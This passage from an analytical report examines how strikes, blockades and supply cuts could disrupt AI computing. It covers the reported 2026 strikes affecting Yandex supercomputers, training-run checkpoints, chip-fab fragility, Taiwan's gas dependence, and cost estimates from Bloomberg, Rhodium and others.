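Their main reason was the way Yandex cools its servers. Yandex's *Energy Efficiency* confirms that its data centres use what the company calls direct free cooling, in which fans draw in outside air, pass it through filters and blow it across the racks. During a fire, that air may carry soot. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, and the conductors on a modern circuit board are so close together that particles settling between them can cause short circuits. Other products of the fire can corrode the metal. A fire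 could therefore ruin a supercomputer without reaching its racks.

The specialists acknowledged that much depended on the condition of the filters, and thought liquid-cooled parts would survive a fire better. Yandex had begun installing liquid cooling in the summer of 2026, but the specialists doubted it had converted every site. If soot had reached the boards, cleaning them could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

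On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them. They were "now being deployed at new computing sites" (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). This statement was the company's first comment on their condition since the attacks, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three machines work independently, so Yandex can put them in different places.

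Yandex's statement is better evidence than an argument based on the cooling design, because its engineers have handled the machines. But Yandex needs to reassure its customers, and it has published nothing that would let outsiders check the statement. Moving the servers is weak evidence of their condition, because a company would also take contaminated servers out of a burnt building to clean them.

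A new speed test would be more informative. Chervonenkis, the most powerful of the three, has 199 servers with 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. It reached 21,530 teraflops, or trillions of calculations a second, in the November 2021 edition of the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. If it came close to that figure again in a test that outsiders could verify, nearly all its chips must have survived. Corrosion can take longer to show, so the number of boards that failed over the following months would also be useful evidence.

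Even if Yandex is right, it lost computing time because of the strikes. The machines were still offline on 26 October, 18 days after the attack on Sasovo and 15 days after the one on Vladimir.

### What backups and checkpoints save

When a storage drive burns, the data on it is lost unless there is a copy somewhere the same attack will not reach. The copy also has to be recent, because a company that backs up its records every night can lose up to a day of transactions, even if its new servers are ready within an hour.

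A running service, such as a payment system or a chatbot, can restart on other computers if its operator has the software, the data and enough spare capacity. Careem did this overnight. Restarting elsewhere is harder when thousands of customers have to move at once, or when the service depends on other services that are also down. In the UAE, many AWS services could not recover until its storage and database services did, so AWS repaired those first.

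AI companies can also move inference between sites fairly easily. A finished model is a set of files, and a company that serves it from several data centres has several copies, so it still has the model if one site is destroyed. The company does lose capacity, and users may get slower replies or lower usage limits.

Losing some of the GPUs normally halts an entire training run, and the partly trained model disappears from their memory when the power goes off. Companies therefore save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They need these even in peacetime because something often breaks in a cluster of many thousands of chips. After a failure, they load the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since.

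A checkpoint stored in the same building may burn with the GPUs, but sending a copy elsewhere costs little compared with the cluster. A common training method needs about 14 bytes for each parameter: two for the working value, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that guide the next update. A trillion-parameter model would therefore have a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-a-second link could send in about 19 minutes. The company also needs copies of its training data and software, but these change much less often.

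### How long a strike delays a training run

Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run and loses half its cluster on day 60. It has a recent checkpoint at another site, so it keeps almost all of the first 60 days' work. The remaining work would have taken the full cluster 30 days. Half the cluster needs 60 days, so the run ends on day 120, 30 days late.

If the full cluster needed R more days to finish a job and a share s of it survives the strike, the delay is R × (1/s − 1) days. A strike that destroyed half the cluster would delay a 90-day job by 80 days if it came on day 10, and by five days if it came on day 85.

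If the strike destroys the whole cluster, the delay is the time needed to find another of the same size (T in the table). In all the cases below, the strike happens on day 60.

| Share of cluster lost | Checkpoint at another site? | Run ends | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Yes | Day 100 | 10 days |
| One half | Yes | Day 120 | 30 days |
| One half | No, and the local copy is lost | Day 240 | 150 days |
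| All | Yes | Day 90 + T | T days |
| All | No | Day 150 + T | 60 days + T |

If half the cluster survives, the checkpoint saves 120 days, because without it the company would have to repeat 60 days of work at half speed.

These figures are probably too low for a real strike. They assume that the surviving half restarts immediately and runs at half the original speed. But that half may share a power supply or cooling plant with the half that burned, and a fire brigade may shut down the whole building, as in the AWS case. Engineers would also need time to reconfigure the job for fewer chips.

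Any of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing could move the job to chips used for other work. This might shorten the delay to days or weeks, but it would interrupt the other work. A smaller developer would have to rent computing capacity. Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells AWS services, told Haranas in September that people did not realise "how scarce the compute capacity" was. Copie has a commercial interest in AWS building more capacity, but AI chip makers are short of parts, which supports his claim.

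### How long replacement equipment takes

Buyers of new accelerators face a wait because of a memory shortage that Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. The length of the wait depends heavily on the buyer. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so it could send servers meant for a new site to a damaged one. A company without existing orders would have to outbid others or wait.

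The electrical equipment can take longer to replace than the chips. Manufacturers build large transformers and gas turbines to order, and in 2025 buyers commonly waited two years or more for either. A data centre that connects to the public grid may not need turbines, but several of the newest AI campuses generate some of their power on site. An operator that has a spare transformer, or can borrow one from another project, avoids most of the wait. AWS has not listed the equipment it is replacing in the Gulf, so it is unclear whether waiting for electrical equipment has delayed its repairs.

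Russia would have most difficulty replacing the chips. Nvidia cannot legally sell it advanced accelerators, because the United States tightened export controls after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to struggle to replace even Yandex's ageing A100s. Yandex's Chervonenkis cluster has about a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, even if each of its A100s counts as a full H100. An American company could replace that many chips with a small order, but Yandex would have to find them through intermediaries, buy second-hand or adapt its software to Chinese accelerators, which Chinese companies also want.

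Sanctions affect power equipment unevenly. Russia makes its own transformers, but the main Western makers of large gas turbines have left its market. T-invariant's estimate that replacing the Nvidia chips would take years is plausible for a whole supercomputer, though replacements for a few dozen ruined boards might be much easier to find. If the three machines did survive, Yandex's wait will depend on how soon the new sites can power and cool them.

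## How chip production can be stopped, at the plant or by cutting its supplies

Replacements for destroyed accelerators have to come from fabs, which are easier to stop than data centres. A power failure of a few minutes can ruin weeks of work, and fabs depend on fuel, gases, chemicals and spare parts from abroad. After accidents, fabs have usually recovered within days or weeks, because the buildings were sound and outside help could reach them. There is much less evidence about how quickly a fab could recover while an enemy was trying to keep it shut.

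### Why a fab stops so easily

A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over three months or longer. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern, etch the pattern into the surface and add a new layer of material, repeating the cycle for dozens of layers. A large fab therefore holds about three months of unfinished production. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) puts the company's total inventory at 87 days, though that includes raw materials and finished chips.

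Many production steps cannot be delayed or interrupted without damaging the wafers. If a wafer sits too long after cleaning, its surface begins to react with the air, and if the power fails while a batch is in a furnace, its layers come out the wrong thickness. The fab may have to scrap wafers that were days from completion, and new ones take three months to reach the same point.

Fans constantly push filtered air through the clean room, since a particle much smaller than a bacterium can spoil a circuit. If the fans stop, dust settles on wafers and machines, and staff have to clean and test the equipment before restarting it. The printing machines align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), so engineers isolate them from the vibration of traffic and footsteps. The plant also needs a constant supply of nitrogen, hydrogen and very pure water.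 Backup generators usually cover only safety systems and the most sensitive equipment, because a large plant uses as much electricity as a small city.

In June 2019 the power failed for about 13 minutes at the Japanese memory plants that Toshiba Memory, now Kioxia, shared with the American company Western Digital. The plants took about a month to return to full production. Western Digital lost roughly six exabytes of flash memory, about half its normal supply for a quarter.

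Fabs also depend on the companies that built their machines. ASML stations engineers at customers' plants to service EUV machines, and supplies replacements for the mirrors and light-source parts that wear out. In October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC after the United States tightened export controls. YMTC kept making chips, so a fab can run for some time without its suppliers' engineers. But YMTC has no EUV machines, and no fab has had to run EUV machines for long without ASML.

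### Earthquakes, fires and power cuts

| Event | What went wrong | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | Days without normal power; broken furnace parts | About two weeks for most production |
| Texas power failure, February 2021 | Utility cut power to three companies' fabs | Four to six weeks |
| Renesas fire, Japan, March 2021 | Fire and smoke in a clean room | Four weeks to restart, 14 weeks to full capacity |
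| Kioxia contamination, Japan, early 2022 | Impure material at two sites | Several weeks |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Scrapped wafers, no structural damage | About three days |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | Scrapped wafers, no structural damage | A few days |

The 1999 earthquake in Taiwan, of magnitude 7.6, killed more than 2,400 people. The fab buildings in Hsinchu, then the centre of the industry, held up well. The fabs' main problem was losing power, because the earthquake had damaged the grid further south. The shaking also broke many of the quartz tubes that hold wafers inside furnaces, and replacements were scarce. Chipmakers later anchored their equipment better and kept more spare parts.

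After a magnitude-7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake* reports that the fabs did not lose power and that the EUV machines were unharmed. TSMC put its loss at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million) after insurance. The figure in the headline is in Korean won, although it is labeled TWD.

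The earthquake of January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost TSMC more because it was closer to some of its most advanced fabs. TSMC (2025) estimated the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* repeats a press estimate of the number of wafers at risk, which TSMC did not confirm. TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reports that production was normal again within a few days. The loss was less than 2% of TSMC's revenue for that month, and the company did not change its forecast for the year.

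During a winter storm in Texas, the utility in Austin told Samsung, NXP and Infineon to shut down their fabs so that homes could have the power. Despite having some warning, Samsung reported damage to about 71,000 wafers and a loss of 300 to 400 billion won, around $300 million. NXP lost about a month's production. A planned shutdown can save some wafers, but engineers have to restart and test thousands of machines afterward.

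A fire at Renesas, a Japanese company that makes chips for cars, burned about 600 square metres of one clean room, or 5% of that floor. The company had to repair or replace more than 20 machines and clean soot from the rest of the room. Carmakers and equipment suppliers, who badly needed the chips, sent workers to help, more than a thousand on some days, but the plant did not return to full capacity until late June.

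Impure material got into production at two Kioxia sites without breaking any equipment, and Western Digital, which shares their output, lost about seven exabytes of flash memory. In 2019, a faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, cost TSMC about $550 million in revenue for the quarter.

These accidents are good evidence that brief interruptions are expensive and that fabs recover from them, but they are probably a poor guide to an attack. Taiwanese engineers have designed fabs to withstand earthquakes since 1999, but not explosions. Suppliers could also fly in parts and people after every accident. An enemy could stop them from arriving, or strike again during repairs, as Russia did with Ukraine's power grid.

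The Renesas fire is the closest comparison, since a strike would probably start fires too. It suggests that minor damage inside a clean room could close a plant for a month and reduce its output for a few months. A leading-edge fab would probably take longer to recover, because Renesas was making older kinds of chip and could find replacement machines more easily.

Few chip plants have been attacked. Ukrainian drones hit Kremniy EL, a Russian maker of military electronics in Bryansk, in January 2025, and the company suspended work. Its technology is decades behind TSMC's, so the attack is weak evidence of how long a modern fab would take to recover.

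### How long a new fab takes

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and raise production to high volume. A company that rebuilt a lost fab for an existing process could skip much of the development but would still need years. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024.

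A chip plant still needs months of work after its building is finished. According to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC had finished construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but did not plan volume production there until the second half of 2027, at least 14 months later. In that time engineers install and adjust the machines, run test wafers and raise the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Customers then qualify the fab by checking that its chips match those from existing plants.

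ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024. At that rate, replacing 100 machines destroyed in a war would take more than two years of its output, leaving none for other chipmakers in the meantime. TSMC plans its present expansion with its suppliers well in advance, so it does not expect equipment to limit that expansion, but the suppliers would have no such notice of a sudden loss.

Staff may be harder to replace than machines. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it could not find enough local workers who knew how to install advanced equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. The settings for each process can be backed up in another country, but it takes experienced staff to adjust them for a particular set of machines and work out why a yield has dropped. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because production needs to be close to its research staff. An attack that killed or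 scattered those people would also delay the fabs TSMC is building abroad.

Losing a single fab would be much less serious. TSMC is already converting some 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and it can move some work between generations. Accelerator makers could also outbid phone companies for some of the remaining wafers, though perhaps not as many as they wanted. When capacity was tight in April 2026, TSMC said it did not "play favorites among our customers".

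### Eleven days of gas

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy. Gas supplies 50.6% of its electricity, coal 31.2%, renewables 15.4% and nuclear power 1%, according to government figures in *封鎖啟示錄* (2026), by the Taiwanese broadcaster SET News. In February 2026 Taiwan had five months of oil in storage but only 11 days of natural gas.

Natural gas is difficult to store because it arrives by ship as a liquid at about −160 °C and needs expensive insulated tanks. Taiwan burns very little oil for electricity, so its large oil reserve would be of limited help in keeping the power on.

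The most detailed public study of what would happen without imports comes from CSIS. Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, describes 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade, with a model that calculates Taiwan's fuel, electricity and industrial output week by week. The model assumes that the government gives chip plants priority for power and water until people's health and safety are at risk. In the worst case, where nothing gets through, events run as follows:

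- In week 3 the gas has run out and electricity production falls to 73% of normal. Other factories halve their output, but chip plants carry on.
- In week 9 the coal runs out too. Electricity falls to 24%, and chip production stops.
- In week 21 the oil runs out, which leaves 17%, enough only for emergency services and ten hours of power a day in homes.

With two more weeks of fuel and a rationing plan prepared in advance, the government could keep chip production above half until week 12 and delay the shutdown of most of the economy until week 18.

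Taiwan's position may now be worse than in the basic case, which assumed that the last nuclear plant was still running. Taiwan shut that plant in May 2025. Cancian also tested a future system with no nuclear power, less coal, and more gas and renewables. In that test, chip production fell to half by week 3 and the economy reached the crisis level in week 7. Taiwan's electricity system in 2026 has moved some way towards that one, so a forecast of nine weeks is probably too long.

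Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen (2025), in *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines*, expect that Taiwan's grid would lose half its capacity if China succeeded in restricting the island's gas supply. That loss is close to gas's share of Taiwan's electricity and larger than the 27% drop in CSIS's basic case. The three researchers think Taiwan's leaders would eventually have to choose between powering hospitals and homes and powering industry, including TSMC.

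Halving a fab's electricity would cut its output by more than half, because the fans, pumps and cooling need almost as much power when few wafers are moving. TSMC would do better to shut some fabs in an orderly way and run the rest normally, and it could then keep open the plants that make accelerators. In Cancian's model, chip and electronics makers lose 44% of their electricity when national electricity production falls to 40% of normal, and 92% when it falls to 20%. Chip output could fall by more or less than that, depending on which plants closed.

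### The closure of Hormuz as a test

The war with Iran has tested part of this argument. Before the war, Qatar supplied about a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas (LNG), on tankers that have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Attacks in March 2026 also damaged Ras Laffan, Qatar's main export plant.

Taiwan did not lose power. In April the government said it had secured enough gas through at least May, and TSMC expected no near-term disruption. Liu (2026), in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*, reported that CPC, the state energy company, hoped Qatari gas would start arriving again in early September if the strait reopened. The war spread to the Red Sea instead, and Taiwan brought forward its winter fuel planning. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*, reported that domestic supply was still stable in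 late July.

Qatar's LNG exports have been slow to recover. About 17% of its LNG capacity was still offline in September, according to Gnana's *Qatar LNG won’t return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say* (2026). The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reported that shipments to important Asian and European buyers would stay suspended into November and early December. Gulf oil shipments were recovering in October, but Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026) found no similar recovery in gas. LNG loadings had reached about half their pre-war level by 10 November, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026).

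Taiwan paid for the replacement gas. Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget* describes a government package of NT$607.6 billion ($19.8 billion), with nearly 70% for energy subsidies and investment. TSMC had little trouble, with revenue up 12% in the second quarter of 2026, to $40.2 billion, and a higher profit margin.

Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, warned in July that an interruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry rejected this and defended the resilience of the chip supply chain (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). The ministry was right about the Hormuz crisis, which Taiwan got through by buying gas elsewhere. But a Chinese blockade would stop tankers from every country, and Taiwan stores only enough gas for eleven days.

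### Helium and neon

Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching and to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Producers separate helium from natural gas, so when Qatar's gas plants stopped, its helium production stopped too. Taiwan seemed vulnerable to the loss of this supply. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. That figure also covers neon, argon and other rare gases, so it is only a rough guide to Taiwan's dependence on Qatari helium.

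On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took this as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. But by then chipmakers had found other suppliers. The United States has become the main source of rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

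The helium shortage was still severe in November, when Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that the war had cut off about 30% of world supply. But it has had little effect on the cost of making chips. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected to lose about half a percentage point of its profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026. TSMC had several suppliers and a safety stock. Chipmakers need fairly little helium for each wafer and can pay more for it than most other users, so other buyers probably ran short first.

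Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an earlier shortage, of neon. The lasers in older lithography machines use a gas mixture that is mostly neon, and these machines print many of the layers even in chips made with EUV. At the time of the invasion in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped production. Prices rose more than tenfold in some markets, but the shortage did not cause a general halt in chipmaking.

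An earlier price rise, after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, had led chipmakers to hold more stock, recycle some of the gas, and start buying from China and elsewhere. In both crises, fabs adapted because they could draw on stocks until new suppliers were ready. An embargo on one gas from one country therefore seems unlikely to stop production for long, even if that country supplies half the market.

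### Chemicals, memory and shipping

A few chemicals may be harder to replace than neon or helium. Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresists, and chipmakers spend months testing a new one before using it in production. Photoresist also degrades in storage, so a fab cannot stockpile several years' supply. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a plastic film to South Korea. Korean fabs did not shut down, but Japan had only required export licences, and a complete ban might have shut them down.

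Accelerator production also depends on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. If SK Hynix and Samsung stopped deliveries, TSMC could still make processors but could not finish most accelerators. Micron is much too small to replace both, and makes a lot of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. South Korea imports nearly all its oil and gas, so fighting in the seas around Taiwan could affect its fabs even if nobody attacked them.

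Finished chips and most chip materials are light, and companies normally send them by air. Cancian therefore does not treat shipping as a limit on chip production. He assumes in the model that planes can still fly, and that either civilian airlines get permission to carry hazardous chemicals and gases or military aircraft carry them. Both assumptions could fail in a war. An airlift could supply the fabs with photoresist, but not the power stations with enough fuel.

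### Strike, blockade and quarantine

A strike would be the fastest way to stop a fab, and the hardest to reverse. The plant would immediately lose production and most of its unfinished wafers. Minor damage might take months to repair, judging by the Renesas case, and a destroyed leading-edge fab would take years to replace. China could also stop many fabs at once, without destroying them, by bombing the electricity grid. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Matthew Cancian pointed out that Taiwan lacks the depth and land borders that have helped Ukraine survive such attacks.

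A blockade stops production more slowly. CSIS's shipping experts all thought commercial lines would obey Chinese notices to stay away. Ships would also lose their insurance, because almost all shipping contracts contain a clause that ends cover if major powers fight. Taiwan would need its own ships, but it had only two LNG tankers under its flag in the basic scenario.

In the wargames, Taiwan lost 40% of incoming ships when it faced Chinese submarines and mines without American forces. In one game with American escorts, more than a hundred merchant ships were lost, and electricity fell as low as 35% of normal but had recovered by week 20. Chip output in such a war would probably fall sharply for some weeks and then recover.

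Fabs would also need time to recover after a blockade. Fuel might arrive within days of a settlement, but restarting the fabs would take four to six weeks, judging by the Texas shutdown, and the first new wafers would take another three months. TSMC could shorten the delay by using the weeks before the power ran out to finish the most advanced wafers and leave the rest at steps where they can safely wait.

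A customs quarantine would be milder still. Chinese coast guard ships would stop and inspect vessels, and Beijing would call this law enforcement inside its own country. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at the CSIS launch that a blockade, unlike a quarantine, is an act of war under international law. He thought China might justify a quarantine by alleging violations of its laws on making or exporting chips. Inspectors could then hold up accelerators at the border while the fabs worked normally, though China would have to control air freight to do this.

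In a 2025 exercise run by Singleton and colleagues, the China team combined coast guard patrols with cyberattacks and rumours of blackouts, and pressed Qatar to delay gas shipments to Taiwan. The participants saw Qatar's response as pivotal. The Hormuz crisis makes that doubtful, since Taiwan lost its normal Qatari supply for months and the fabs kept running. The American team expected to arrange replacement cargoes within 24 to 72 hours, although a ship from the United States would take weeks to arrive. To have much effect on chip production, a quarantine would have to stop those cargoes too, which would make it close to a blockade.

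| Method | When output falls | How easily it can be undone | Likely effect on accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on fabs | Immediately | Months for limited damage, years for a destroyed leading-edge fab | Severe if several plants are lost; smaller if TSMC can move the work |
| Strike on the grid | Immediately | Weeks or months, if the attacks stop | Severe, because fabs and packaging plants lose power together |
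| Blockade | After about three to nine weeks if nothing gets through | Fuel in days, new chips after four months or more | Severe if gas and coal run out, temporary if convoys succeed |
| Customs quarantine | Perhaps never | Within days, if fabs have kept running | Small unless China stops fuel or chip exports |

Some chip production would continue even if every fab in Taiwan closed. Huawei would still make accelerators in China, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel have advanced fabs elsewhere. These plants could supply only a small part of what Taiwan does now, and many of the chips made abroad still go to Taiwan for packaging.

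### How long installed chips last

Accelerators already in data centres would keep running after the fabs stopped. Operators would also receive new ones for a few months, because some finished modules would already be in warehouses and server factories outside Taiwan.

The best public evidence on how often accelerators fail comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. Over 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory. If each of these had permanently disabled a GPU, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its GPUs in a year at that rate. The real figure is probably lower, since technicians can fix some faults with a restart or a repair.

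The table starts with 100 units of computing capacity and compares that 9% with a lower rate of 3%. The last column assumes that supply continues and capacity doubles every year, which is slower than the largest single sites have grown recently.

| Years after supply stops | 3% fail each year | 9% fail each year | Supply continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 91 | 200 |
| 2 | 94 | 83 | 400 |
| 3 | 91 | 75 | 800 |
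| 5 | 86 | 62 | 3,200 |

Failure rates may rise as the chips get older, and operators would also run short of power supplies, cables and network parts. But they could take parts from dead servers, and companies keep accelerators for a long time. Yandex's A100s have been in use since 2021 and were still worth moving to new sites after the strikes of October 2026.

After two years without new chips, the world would still have more than four-fifths of its AI computing, but only about a fifth to a quarter of what it would have had if production had continued. Chatbots and other services could continue, and companies could keep training models of the present size. A developer that wanted a cluster four times larger would have to divert chips from serving its users or buy them from a competitor.

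## What the losses would cost and who would bear them

Losing Taiwan's chips for a year would cost the world trillions of dollars, far more than the chips sell for, because factories often cannot finish a car or phone that is missing one component. A strike on a data centre would do much less economic damage. The owner would bear most of it, since ordinary insurance excludes war damage and attacking states rarely pay compensation.

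### Estimates for a war or blockade

The most widely quoted estimates come from Bloomberg Economics (2026), the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg. It modelled a war between the United States and China over Taiwan and, separately, a year-long Chinese blockade. *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, published in December 2022 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, covers only a blockade.

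Also in 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, hired the consultancy McKinsey to study what would happen if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving. The results stayed confidential until Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* described them in 2026. In 2023, staff at the US International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency, asked the narrower question of how much more American buyers would pay for logic chips, the kind that process data. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, summarises their working paper. The Atlantic Council (2023), another think tank, studied the effects of sanctions with Rhodium.

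| Estimate | Scenario | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | US-China war over Taiwan | World output lost in the first year | $10.6 trillion (9.6%) |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade lasting a year | World output lost in the first year | 5.3%, or about $5.9 trillion |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade that stops all Taiwan's trade | Yearly revenue, trade and finance at risk | Over $2 trillion |
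| McKinsey, reported by Mickle | Loss of Taiwan's chips | National output lost | US: 11% ($2.5 trillion); China: 16% ($2.8 trillion) |
| ITC staff, reported by ITIF | Major disruption to US chip trade with Taiwan | Price of logic chips in the US | 59% increase |
| Atlantic Council and Rhodium | Severe sanctions on China by the G7 countries | Trade and financial flows disrupted | Over $3 trillion |

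These results differ partly because they measure different things. Rhodium's figure is mostly company revenue. A phone maker's revenue includes the cost of parts bought from other firms, so it is larger than the maker's own contribution to gross domestic product (GDP). But Rhodium also leaves out sanctions, fighting and knock-on losses in other industries, and calls its total a floor. The ITC figure is the price of one type of product. It is of little use for estimating national output losses unless one also knows how far buyers would cut production.

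Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62% of its capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. Bloomberg starts from these figures and assumes that factories using the chips cut their output by about the same proportions. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting chips, and output outside China falls by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other products that need chips. Bloomberg then estimates the effects on suppliers, such as steelworks that sell to car plants.

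A blockade would reduce world output by an estimated 5.3%. The industries that use chips directly happen to account for the same share of world output, so even if all of them cut production by 60%, the direct loss would be 3.2%. At least two percentage points of the estimated loss must therefore come from suppliers, trade and financial markets.

Some evidence supports the assumption that one missing chip stops a whole product. Rhodium notes that during the chip shortage of 2021, car production fell by around 13% across Europe and nearly 20% in Germany. But manufacturers can save scarce chips for their most valuable products, and over a year they can redesign some of the others, so Bloomberg's proportional cuts may be too large. The cuts could also be too small if the missing chips have no substitute. Bloomberg calculates that a complete halt in every industry that depends on chips would push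 the cost of a war above 15% of world output.

McKinsey's result is harder to reconcile with the others. It estimates that the United States would lose 11% of its output from a chip cut-off alone, while Bloomberg estimates a loss of 6.6% in a full war with China. McKinsey may have assumed larger knock-on effects, but its report is confidential, so outsiders cannot check. Biden administration officials, who wanted companies to move production out of Taiwan, had encouraged the study. McKinsey also found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips for several months, whereas Bloomberg expects inventories to run out within weeks.

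Even Taiwan's share of production varies between studies. Rhodium used 92% for the most advanced logic chips, from a 2021 industry report, whereas Bloomberg's 62% reflects capacity in 2024. The studies also define "advanced" differently, so the difference does not mean that Taiwan's share fell by a third in three years.

Bloomberg's estimate of the total loss has barely changed since its first version in 2024, which was about $10 trillion, but its estimate of China's loss has fallen from 16.7% of GDP, the figure quoted in USIP's *Costly Conflict*, to 11%. Bloomberg Economics used 2018 trade data in the first version and 2022 data in the second. In the newer model, Chinese factories also benefit from the chips that China stops exporting, which may explain some of the fall. Estimates for single countries are evidently sensitive to such choices, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them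 to predict whether the cost would deter Beijing.

Outside Taiwan, the heaviest losses in the war scenario fall on countries that would not have started the war. South Korea loses 23% of GDP, Japan 14.7% and the European Union 10.9%. Taiwan's 40% loss is an assumption based on other modern wars. Poorer countries would suffer in ways that a GDP model may not capture. Rhodium expects China to pause new lending abroad, which would hurt countries such as Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Laos that have relied on Chinese lending to refinance old loans.

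All the Bloomberg figures cover only the first year. In that year it makes little difference whether Taiwan's fabs are destroyed or cut off, because their chips are unavailable either way. But destroyed fabs would stay shut much longer, so the first-year figure probably understates the cost of a war that destroys them.

### How much of the loss comes from chips

Bloomberg divides the damage into losses from chips, trade and finance. The only published split is for South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of the 23% loss to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. Chips account for about two-thirds of the total, but the share may be lower elsewhere because South Korea has an unusually large electronics industry.

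Rhodium's estimates for a blockade show a similar proportion. About $1.6 trillion of the activity at risk is revenue in industries that depend on Taiwanese chips, $565 billion is Taiwan's other trade, and $270 billion is Chinese trade that would lose its financing. The match with the Korean split is partly coincidence, because Rhodium counts revenue and trade while the other study counts lost GDP.

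These shares also overstate how much the world would save if chip supplies continued but trade was still disrupted. When a chip shortage and a loss of trade hit the same industry, Bloomberg counts only the larger loss. Suppose a factory would lose 60% of its output for lack of chips and 40% because it couldn't reach its export markets. The model records only the 60% loss. If the factory got its chips, it would still lose 40%.

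Nobody has published a figure for sanctions' share of the total. Bloomberg models sanctions as tariffs and a complete stop to US-China trade, and counts their effects together with those of disrupted shipping. Disrupted shipping alone could do a lot of damage, because more than a fifth of the world's seaborne trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022. The $3 trillion in the sanctions study is the value of trade and financial flows that severe measures could disrupt. The loss of output would be smaller, because companies would reroute some of that trade.

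CSIS's *Scared Strait* argues that if war broke out or seemed imminent, the reaction in financial markets would at first do far more harm than financial sanctions, while damage to the rest of the economy would take longer to appear. One way the harm would spread from markets to the rest of the economy is through trade finance, the short-term credit that pays for goods in transit and supports up to a third of world trade. Banks that feared sanctions would stop lending to Chinese companies before any government ordered them to.

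In *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium say they think investors would tolerate a good deal of escalation, because they would consider a full war too ruinous to be likely, and then sell quickly once war seemed inevitable. If they are right, the cost of a minor crisis could stay small for weeks and then jump within days.

Bloomberg's model assumes that a war would shake markets about as much as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in 2022. That seems low for a war between the two largest economies. Bloomberg warns that the shock could be greater because investors now depend heavily on AI.

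### What AI investment adds

The largest American technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of US shares. TSMC's ten biggest customers had a combined market value of $14 trillion in February 2026. If those companies' shares fell by 30%, investors would lose $4.2 trillion. A fall in share prices makes households spend less and companies invest less, though it is not itself a loss of output.

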